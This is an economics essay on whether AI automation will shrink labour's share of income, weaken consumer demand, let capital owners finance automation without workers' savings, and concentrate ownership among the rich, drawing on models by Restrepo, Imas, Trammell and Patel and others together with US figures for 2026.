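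Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, builds a model in which improvements in AI raise wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold well above the usual estimates. But those estimates come largely from machines that needed operators, such as tractors and office computers, and the elasticity could be much higher for a system that needs none. The estimates may be a fair guide to AI that does part of a job, but they are of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, which by definition can do all of it.

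### Whether the share must fall to zero

In an essay, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel predict that AI will drive labour's share of income to zero. The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that this is an extreme case, which requires either that machines substitute perfectly for people or that capital accumulates without end. Otherwise, he says, capital's share might rise from its historical 30–40% to 70% or 80% and then stop.

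Perfect substitution between compute and people would not by itself make labour's share of income negligible. In Restrepo's equation, the two are perfect substitutes at every level of compute, yet people still receive half of all income when Q is 100. The disagreement is therefore about the accumulation of compute, which Restrepo assumes rather than derives.

Investors buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return that savers want. Albrecht suggests that leading AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete, while savers want a 3% return. A $100 machine would then have to earn $33 a year. Machines could keep accumulating forever only if new ones still earned 33% a year, no matter how many already existed. Otherwise, accumulation would stop and labour would keep some share of income.

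Albrecht identifies a gap in Restrepo's model, but obsolescence also makes compute cheaper. If a $100 machine loses 30% of its value in a year because the same capacity then costs only $70, the new machine needs to earn about $23. Rapid progress therefore raises the required rate of return while lowering the price of compute. Total compute could keep growing until another input, such as energy, limited it.

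Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003 but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. A task may also stay too expensive to automate long after it becomes technically possible. They cite a study which found that, for jobs computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

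But a slowdown in chips protects labour's share only if algorithms also stop improving. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models between 2014 and 2023, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. In Restrepo's equation, cutting the compute needed for every task to a tenth has the same effect on labour's share as having ten times the compute. With Q fixed at 100, H would fall from 100 to 10, and the share from 50% to 9%.

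Some essential physical work might be impossible to automate. Marc Bara of ESADE Business School adds this possibility to Restrepo's model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as gripping a cup, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as algebra. Bara shows that if AI can never do some essential physical task, people can keep a fixed share of income forever. If the economy spends 30% of its income on such work, labour's share stays at 30% however much compute there is.

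This result holds only if the elasticity of substitution between physical and mental work is exactly one. With a lower elasticity, labour would receive nearly all income, but output would stop growing because there would be too little physical work to match the mental work. With a higher elasticity, the economy could grow without much more physical work, and labour's share would fall to zero.

It also needs the cost of automation to be infinite, because a very high cost only delays automation. In Bara's example, labour starts with all the income, and its share falls to half when AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years. Physical work follows after about 92 years. These times assume that compute grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every year, physical automation would take 27 years. An infinite cost is also hard to defend on physical grounds, because the human body does this work on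 roughly 100 watts.

People's preferences may be a stronger reason for some human work to last. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort and achievement are what spectators pay to see. They also note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment. If people always spent a fifth of all income on services that only humans could provide, wages could grow as fast as the economy. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. His reply is much less persuasive for sport, but it is persuasive for medicine, since few parents would keep a sick child from a far better doctor because it was a machine.

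Thompson and colleagues add that growth would only require AI to take over a set of tasks that could expand output without limit by themselves, not every job. Human athletes could then keep their jobs while nearly all growth came from compute. People could also lose much of their influence even if labour's share of income stayed above zero. If compute in Restrepo's example stopped growing at 900 units, labour would still receive 10% of income, but the economy would lose only 5% of its output if half of all workers stopped working.

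### When a falling share raises wages

The average wage per hour equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If output is $100 per hour and the share is 60%, the wage is $60. Suppose automation lowers the share to 50%. The wage rises to $65 if output per hour reaches $130, but drops to $55 if it reaches only $110.

Autor and Kausik estimate that past automation was mostly of the first kind. They find that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve countries they study. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. By their calculation, the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in inflation-adjusted US wages between 1954 and 2019.

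The method has a problem with units, however. In the simplest version of their model, where the elasticity is one, a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by

labour share × ln(capital per hour worked) − 1

per cent. With a share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, that is a rise of 2.2%. But $200 is also 0.2 thousand dollars, and with that number the formula gives a fall of 2.0%. The model assumes that overall productivity stays the same when the share changes, and what counts as "the same" depends on the units. This makes the estimates weak evidence about the size of the effect, or even its direction.

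The wage arithmetic is still sound, and it fits Restrepo's result that total pay can rise while labour's share falls. But not every fall in the share is good for workers. Autor and Kausik find that, for a given amount of capital per worker, some share between zero and one is best for wages, and going below it lowers them. The average wage can also rise while many people lose. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If the share falls because dominant firms raise their prices or hold down pay, they expect wages to fall, with no gain in output to compensate.

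### The US figures for 2026

American output and productivity both grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation, and gross domestic income, which adds up everyone's earnings from production, grew at 4.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, but only 2.1% over the full year.

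Employees' share of that income fell to 49.6% while corporate profits reached a record share, International Business Times reports. Among businesses outside farming, labour costs per unit of output rose 2.4% from a year earlier, while all other payments per unit, including profits, rose 6.0%.

The 49.6% figure leaves out the self-employed, so it is not comparable with the labour share of about 60% that many writers quote. Self-employed people's earnings count as business income even when they are mostly pay for work. Suppose employees receive $50 out of every $100 of income, and self-employed people receive $10, of which $7 pays for their labour. Counting employees alone gives a labour share of 50%, while counting all work gives 57%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects for this by assuming that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. That is one reason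 its labour share for the quarter was higher, at 53.0%.

Even the 60% figure for labour's share depends on the source. Autor and Kausik report a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Their 1987 figure is higher than any in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for nonfarm businesses, which peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Most of the ten-point gap between an older 60% figure and the new 49.6% comes from a change of definition rather than a loss to workers.

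In that series, the labour share was 63.9% in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So of the 11 points workers have lost since 2000, they lost between 7 and 10 before today's AI existed. The most recent movements are also small enough that revisions can change them. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second-quarter share at 52.8%, which is below the third quarter's record low, so it must have since revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

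Researchers have many other explanations for the decline. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) list technology, globalisation, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and changes in the workforce. They note that the studies together explain the fall "many times over", so at least some of the estimates must be too high. Part of the decline may be due to accounting. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites work by Zidar and Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to business owners who report pay for their own work as profit to save tax. When a doctor does this, the measured labour share falls even though the doctor treats the same patients for the same money.

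In recent figures, the latest fall in labour's share looks much like earlier ones. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains predate AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the decline since the pandemic with earlier ones in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). They found that the share moved with the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity within the economy contributed about as much as in the past.

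AI may still have caused some of the fall since 2022, but its effect cannot be isolated from a single national percentage. Researchers could compare industries that adopted AI early with those that did not, though Grossman and Oberfield warn that such comparisons can mislead. If law firms replace staff with AI and lower their fees, their labour share falls. Their clients may then spend the savings in restaurants, where wages make up a large part of the bill, so the national share could fall much less than the comparison suggests.

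## Whether growth can continue without human savers and customers

Workers are also customers, so an economy that stops paying them would seem bound to run out of buyers. If it did, gradual disempowerment would limit itself, because firms could not keep profiting from replacing the people who buy their products. Martin Ford made this argument in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013). He reasoned that investors back new ideas only if they expect healthy demand, so a future with few viable consumers would bring less innovation and eventually less growth.

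Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the worry with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who eat only fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing, so total demand is 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but most stand idle.

The objection is much weaker in an economy that, unlike the island, has a government, investment, and owners who sometimes want new things.

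### Where demand can come from

GDP is household spending plus government purchases, investment and exports, minus imports. Investment here means spending on things that last, such as machines, buildings and software, rather than buying shares.

In a hypothetical closed economy with an output of 100, workers spend all their wages, and the government collects 15 in taxes on profits and spends all of it. Firms then replace the workers who earn half of all wages.

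| | Start | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' spending | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Owners' household spending | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Government purchases | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Investment | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Output | 100 | 70 | 140 |
| Profits before tax | 40 | 40 | 110 |

In the boom, household spending falls from 70 to 55, yet output grows by 40%. Firms sell chips, robots and power stations to one another, and their owners fund these purchases with the 70 they have left after taxes and personal spending.

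In the slump, firms cut their wage bill by 30 but lose 30 in sales, so profits don't rise. Replacing workers makes owners as a group richer only if someone spends more. The government could do this by borrowing and spending another 30, which would bring output back to 100.

AI systems can also place orders on behalf of a person or an organisation. How these purchases enter GDP depends on what the system buys. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that building and equipping a data centre counts as investment, while computing services bought by other industries count as intermediate inputs, the costs of producing something else. An AI agent that rents computing capacity all day therefore adds to GDP only if it helps produce something a final buyer wants, or if the data centre expands to serve it.

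In an interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel describes a largely closed machine economy, in which AI builds factories and does research mostly to support more building and research. One might object that machines are worth building only if they eventually make something for consumers. Someone must still want this economy to keep running, but that could be a few owners with expensive ambitions.

It is unclear whether those owners would run out of things to want. Imas gives the example of artificial light, which became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expects that once people have enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, they will spend the rest of their money on singers. People found new things to buy instead, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Computing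 capacity currently fits Trammell's story better. Patel notes that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, even though the world has far more computing capacity.

### When owners spend too little

Imas also works out how large a slump could be. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. With labour's share of income at 60%, people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend a basic 38 whatever their income. Without investment,

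output = basic spending / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend),

which gives 38 / 0.38 = 100. If labour's share then falls to 5%, people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

Investment could prevent this fall or make it worse. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until firms borrow the money and invest it. In Imas's example, investment would have to rise from 15% to more than half of output to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough, weak sales lead firms to invest less, and output drops to about 37. Investing half of output would be extraordinary, though China has invested around 40% of its output for two decades.

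Imas concludes that AI will "probably not" shrink the economy, partly because labour's share would have to fall a long way first. How far it would have to fall depends on how much more people buy as prices drop. With the numbers above, output would start to shrink once labour's share dropped below 57%, three points under its starting level. The US share has fallen by much more than three points since 2000 while output kept growing, so the version without investment exaggerates the danger from ordinary declines. Imas's other reasons are stronger. People keep inventing new things to buy, and governments would probably respond before output fell for long.

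### Why firms might replace too many workers

No single firm has much reason to protect the spending power of customers it shares with its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which replacing a worker saves one firm money but reduces sales for every firm.

In an example based on their illustrative figures, seven firms pay a wage of $100 for work that AI can do for $30, so replacing a worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so the worker's income falls by $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5.

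Installing AI also has a cost, which rises evenly from zero for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each firm stops installing AI when automating the next job would cost more than the firm would gain.

| | Each firm decides alone | All firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per job, before installation | $65 | $35 |
| Jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Added profit per original job | $1.63 | $6.13 |

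All seven firms would earn more if they all automated less, but a firm that held back alone would still lose the sales its rivals' automation destroyed. The firms therefore wouldn't keep a promise to hold back. More competitors make the problem worse, because each bears a smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 and stop at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation. In this example, a tax of $30 per automated job would lead each firm to choose 35%.

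In the basic model, however, output never falls. A job yields the same amount whether a person or AI does it, so the lost spending lowers prices instead of production. The model also has no investment, and owners buy none of the industry's products. If owners spent half their profits on those products, firms would automate about 61% of jobs rather than 65%. The model therefore gives good reason to think that competition can push automation past the point best for firms' profits, but it doesn't give good reason to think that the economy would shrink.

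Total production does fall in the model in Barkan's *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024), where a single firm is the only seller and the only employer. The firm replaces labour with machines, which raises its profit but reduces its output. Barkan does not present this as a description of a real economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite work by Beraja and Zorzi, in which firms automate too much because they ignore the hardship of displaced workers who cannot borrow while they look for new jobs. That problem would arise even with one firm.

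US corporate profits are at a record share of income. If firms were already destroying their own markets, profits would be falling as layoffs mounted. Layoffs attributed to AI are also still few, affecting fewer than one US worker in 5,000 in the first quarter. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on adjusting GDP for inequality, reports that employers blamed AI for 27,645 job cuts in that quarter.

### The Citrini scenario

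Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), written with Alap Shah, describes a hypothetical financial crisis that grows out of this feedback. The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028, and Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction". It is useful as a chain of reasoning to check, but it is not evidence that any of this will happen.

In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Consumer spending weakens, and the United States enters a recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies then default on their loans, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and investors begin to doubt that people who used to be safe borrowers will repay their mortgages. The story calls output that appears in the national accounts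 but never circulates through the rest of the economy "Ghost GDP".

Falling demand does not slow spending on AI in this scenario, because companies fund that spending by cutting their payrolls. For example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples while its combined spending on staff and AI falls by $15 million.

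In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that "Ghost GDP" conflicts with basic accounting, and that one firm's lost revenue is another's cost saving. Albrecht is right that all output that is sold is someone's income. But the accounts also balance in a slump, as in the earlier example, where output falls from 100 to 70. In Citrini's example, $15 million of the money that no longer goes to staff goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Demand falls only if these groups together spend and invest less of it than the workers did.

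Another economist, Brad DeLong, says in his introduction to a reply by the journalist Josh Barro that the memo doesn't explain why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. This criticism holds if most people's incomes rise, but the scenario assumes they don't.

Other critics doubted the scenario's speed. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes the economist Anil Kashyap, who thinks the scenario has large organisations reacting far faster than is plausible. The centre also asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed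 and 10% agreed. Their answers concern share prices, so they are weak evidence on whether demand would collapse.

A recession during an AI investment boom is at least arithmetically possible. In the scenario, the largest data-centre companies invest $150–200 billion a quarter. American households spend about $5.6 trillion a quarter, so a 4% fall in their spending would outweigh that investment. The scenario is weaker in assuming that nobody else, including the government, spends enough to make up the difference. Strong US growth in late 2026 doesn't show whether the scenario is right, because the scenario also has the economy booming until the end of that year.

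### Paying for automation without workers' savings

Investment is also financed partly by people's savings from wages, so automation could reduce its own funding by lowering wages. Imas describes a simulation by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues in which longer-lasting software first raises national income by 7.8%. Wages then fall, young people save less, and income ends up 4.2% below its starting level, with 65% less physical capital. When people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

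Automation breakaway is the point at which income from machines and AI finances further automation without workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define it with a model that has three inputs: physical capital, human labour and artificial labour. Artificial labour is AI capacity that does human tasks but that investors can own and expand like machinery. People save a fixed part of each kind of income, and breakaway occurs when

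saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income ≥ investment needed to continue automating.

The investment has to replace worn-out equipment, maintain the AI and automate further tasks at a given pace.

Breakaway can become easier even when a step of automation makes the economy less productive. In an invented example that follows Edhan and Hellman's equations, capital receives 40% of income, the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is 2, and owners save 40% of what they receive from capital and AI.

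| | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does 40% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 95.0 |
| Capital income | 40 | 38.0 |
| Artificial-labour income | 10 | 19.8 |
| Human labour income | 50 | 37.2 |
| Saving from capital and AI | 20 | 23.1 |
| Investment needed | 22 | 22.5 |
| Surplus | −2 | +0.6 |

Output falls by 5% because there is too little AI capacity to do the extra tasks as well as people did them. But income shifts towards artificial labour, and its owners save enough of it to turn a savings shortfall into a surplus. Workers' income drops by a quarter, but financing automation no longer requires their savings. Edhan and Hellman take the pace of automation as given, so their result shows that owners could finance such a step but doesn't explain why firms would choose it.

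Expanding AI capacity has a different effect from giving AI more tasks. If the set of automated tasks stays the same, more artificial labour raises human income when

elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour < 1 / capital's share of income,

and lowers it when the elasticity is higher. With capital's share at 40%, the threshold is 2.5. At an elasticity of 2, 10% more artificial labour would raise human income by about 0.2% in the example's starting position. At an elasticity of 5, it would lower it by about 0.3%. Saving from capital and AI grows in both cases, so an economy could stop needing workers' savings while their pay was still rising.

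Pay in the remaining jobs is also a poor guide to how workers are doing overall. Suppose each job has five core tasks and needs a person unless AI can do all five, and that AI's ability to do one task is independent of its ability to do the others. When AI can do 90% of all tasks, 41% of jobs still need a person, and this falls to 5% when AI can do 99%. Edhan and Hellman show that average pay in those jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks towards zero.

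### What separates a slump from a boom

Edhan and Hellman assume that firms can sell whatever they produce, so weak demand cannot cause a slump in their model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out investment, so their model cannot produce an investment boom. The outcome therefore depends on whether owners still expect a good return from another data centre or factory once workers have less to spend, which neither model explains.

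A company can dismiss staff in weeks, but a power station takes years to build, so a sudden wave of layoffs could cause a recession even if investment would eventually have replaced the lost spending. A central bank or government could shorten the recession, after which automation might resume. The recession would therefore end growth permanently only if investment stayed weak and nobody else replaced the lost spending.

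A slump would look different in the statistics from a boom without workers. In a slump, sales and investment fall and machines stand idle. In a boom without workers, investment and profits grow while household spending shrinks as a share of output. The United States now has high profits and heavy AI investment, but its growth still depends on households, which do most of the spending.

A slump would give owners a reason to return money to workers, because the owners' sales would fall. That reason would be much weaker in a boom. In the national-accounts example, workers' spending supports 60% of output at the start but only 21% in the boom, so a boycott by workers would cost firms far less. After breakaway, workers also could not stop automation by withholding their savings.

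After breakaway, automation no longer depends on wages, but it still depends on its owners, who include workers with shares or pensions. People's control over the boom would depend on how many of them owned the machines and whether those owners still made the investment decisions themselves.

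## How ownership could concentrate among a few people

If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, each person's income would depend on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when AI took over the work, or to their heirs. Within that group, the largest shares would go to those who saved the most and invested for the very long run.

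The argument assumes a high capital share. Trammell later told Patel in an interview that full automation could in principle raise or lower the share, which might fall if people spent most of their money on services they want a human to provide. He still expects it to rise.

### How unequal ownership is now

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average difference between pairs of people, divided by twice the average holding. If some people shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be the fraction with nothing. A coefficient of 0.75 therefore corresponds roughly to a quarter of the population owning everything.

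Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is uncertain, since they originally used 0.83, from a UBS report that has since gone offline. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise towards 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%.

The assets most likely to gain from AI are concentrated among fewer people than wealth in general. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of Americans held 54% of the public stock that households own. The next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the bottom half held 1%. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.90, which is the value if everyone within each group holds the same amount. Any inequality within a group would raise it. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

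Homes make up about half of what the bottom half of Americans own. A cheap house contributes nothing to building chips or robots. Its value comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. They point out that $411,000, the price of a median US house, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so the land under most houses is a small part of the price.

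More recent figures show wealth becoming slightly more concentrated. In *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, Beren (2026) reports that the top 1% held 32.5% of US household wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve records that begin in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3%. The average household in the top 1% therefore had about 700 times as much wealth as the average one in the bottom half. In *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026), Beren reports that 19.0% of families owned individual stocks in 2025, and that the typical holding among them had grown by 83% to $30,000.

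Income inequality decreased slightly over roughly the same period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Median family income rose 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while the average fell 6%. The record concentration of wealth is therefore probably due more to rising share prices than to a widening pay gap, and it does not show that AI has begun the process Trammell and Patel describe.

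### Why accumulation used to limit itself

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so inequality grows until war or heirs' overspending interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

Their reason is that machines have so far complemented workers, so wages rose when owners added machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, workers receive 60 of them, and the owners then double the number of machines.

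| | Start | Machines double, people still needed | Machines double, machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 | 140 |
| Wages | 60 | 94 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 31 | 80 |
| Income per machine (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | 100 |

The middle column uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and the last column treats people and machines as perfect substitutes. While people are still needed, the owners' saving raises wages by more than half but lowers the owners' income. Any single owner would still gain by adding machines, so the owners as a group keep making workers richer. Once machines can do everything, the same saving doubles the owners' income and leaves wages unchanged. The owners can then reinvest that income and double it again.

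### How small differences compound

If a fortune grows only through reinvested income, then

growth of a fortune = return × (1 − tax rate) × share of after-tax income saved.

Trammell and Patel list four conditions under which inequality would stop growing after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves the same share of income and earns the same return. Every fortune would then grow at the same pace. Income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, far above the record for any country, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

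They expect the conditions on saving and returns to fail. In one example, the top 1% and their heirs start with 32.5% of all capital, and nobody pays tax. Other people earn a 10% annual return on their capital and save half of that return. The top 1% may save 80% of their return, earn 12% a year, or both.

| What differs for the top 1% | Their share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
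| Nothing | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Higher returns | 44% | 55% |
| Higher saving | 66% | 89% |
| Higher saving and returns | 80% | 97% |

Equal saving and equal returns would together stop the spiral of concentration if taxes were also equal and nobody suffered a shock. Equalising only saving or only returns would slow it. Even if all four conditions held, the top 1% would keep the 32.5% share they started with, because equal treatment preserves existing inequality.

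Taxing the richest more heavily than everyone else could reduce concentration. In the last row, a tax of about 48% on the capital income of the top 1% alone would hold their share at its starting level. Shocks can either reduce concentration or increase it. Piketty stresses wars that destroy large fortunes, but ordinary luck in investing makes some people much richer than others even when everyone faces the same odds.

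The last row is a case of relative disempowerment, since after a century the other 99% have 131 times as much capital as they started with but less than 3% of the total.

### Returns that small investors cannot get

Trammell and Patel cite two studies showing that the rich have tended to save more than the poor. In their account, people who persistently save more than others will eventually be among the richest, whatever their reasons for saving.

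The evidence on returns is narrower. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Unlike a household, an endowment can wait decades for a return and has no retirement to pay for.

Trammell and Patel emphasize private firms more. Much of each year's growth comes from small new companies that expand quickly by taking customers from established ones. These companies are usually private while they grow fastest, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. Most people can share in these gains only indirectly, for instance by holding stock in Microsoft, a public company that owns part of OpenAI.

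Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel expect the share to keep rising because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess. Small investors can't pay experts to examine a start-up's technology, as large investors can, so they will offer less for the shares. Extreme inequality would also give firms less reason to list on a stock exchange, since the public would have little money to invest.

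The 19% covers every closely held corporation outside finance, including family businesses that have nothing to do with AI, so it is weak evidence about AI start-ups in particular. But it shows that ownership can move away from public markets for decades without any law requiring it.

Attitudes to risk could also cause wealth to diverge among people with the same saving habits and opportunities. Suppose an investment gains 60% or loses 40% each year with equal probability. Its average return is 10% a year, but someone who puts everything into it turns $100 into $96 after one good year and one bad year, a loss of about 2% a year. Someone who keeps half in cash and rebalances every year turns $100 into $104 over the same two years, a gain of about 2% a year. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to invest that maximises long-run growth, which here is about 42%. Trammell and Patel report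 a mathematical result that, under idealised conditions, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually.

### Inheritance and the end of catching up

Today young people without wealth can build it by saving from their wages. They live on those savings when they retire, so each generation acquires much of its capital itself instead of inheriting it. In a fully automated economy, a person's wealth would depend mainly on how much their parents had, how much of it the parents passed on and how many children shared it. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way of earning it back.

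ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest in the United States, while the youngest families lost wealth over the previous three years. Some of that gap is normal because people save over a lifetime. But if young people could no longer earn wages, they would have to wait for an inheritance, and they would wait longer if people lived longer.

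Trammell and Patel also expect more families to use trusts that prevent heirs from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. US law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 30% and spent 5% would still grow by about a quarter every year.

For a similar reason, poor countries would lose their main means of catching up. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If one country has a tenth of another's income but grows 5% a year while the other grows 2%, it catches up in about 80 years. Once machines no longer need workers, investors have little reason to prefer a country with many people and few machines. Both countries' capital might then grow 10% a year, and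 the tenfold gap would never close.

Some countries could attract investment with energy or minerals, as the Gulf states do now. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources provide only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of those in South Africa. A poor country could also buy shares in foreign AI firms, but only with the savings it already had. Most of the world's population could therefore lose economic influence even if every country divided its own wealth equally.

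### AI advisers, spending and gifts

AI could equalise returns by giving everyone excellent investment advice. Trammell and Patel accept that it might make private firms easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool, but they doubt that it would remove the gap in returns, because larger investors can afford more analysis. Research that costs $10,000 takes 0.1% of a $10 million fortune but 10% of a $100,000 one. Even if returns were fully equal, the difference in saving would remain. In the example above, the top 1%'s share after 50 years would be 66% with equal returns, instead of 80%.

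Rich people might also spend their money, as many heirs have done, but this protects equality only if nearly all of them do it. If ten equally rich families each earn 10% a year on their wealth, and nine save half of that income while the tenth saves 80%, the tenth will own 65% of their combined wealth after a century. Spending by the other nine would leave fewer large owners, and little of that money would reach people without capital, since machines would produce most of what the families bought.

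Gifts could prevent poverty at very little cost to the givers. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world earns today. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger thezvi expects people without capital to depend on charity from governments or private donors, which he notes would take a small share of total wealth. He doesn't regard unequal wealth as a problem in itself, and would happily accept other people owning galaxies if everyone lived long and prosperous lives.

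That is a serious reply to worries about living standards but a much weaker one to worries about influence. People who live on gifts can choose what to consume, but they cannot decide what the donors' capital builds, and they have nothing to withhold if the donors stop giving. thezvi himself thinks the best reason to worry about inequality is that people can turn wealth into political power.

### Whether competition passes the gains to buyers

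Whether AI companies keep the wealth their products create depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two. Economists worry about this when a product is expensive to develop and cheap to supply, as AI models are. Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

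Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They accept that training the best model is very expensive, but argue that matching it some months later is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, a figure that excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later.

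They also doubt that a large customer base gives a company a lasting advantage. Social networks become more useful as more people join, but AI models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts hard problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can build those problems without data from customers.

The leading models were close in quality in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, with Anthropic first at 1,503 and OpenAI fourth at 1,481. These chess-style ratings imply that voters would prefer the first to the fourth about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's model, at 1,424, about 61% of the time. The report also found that the gap between the best models and those with freely downloadable weights reopened in 2025, so followers may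 not always catch up.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. If investment research became cheaper at the same rate, the $10,000 study would cost about $770 a year later, which would help small investors considerably.

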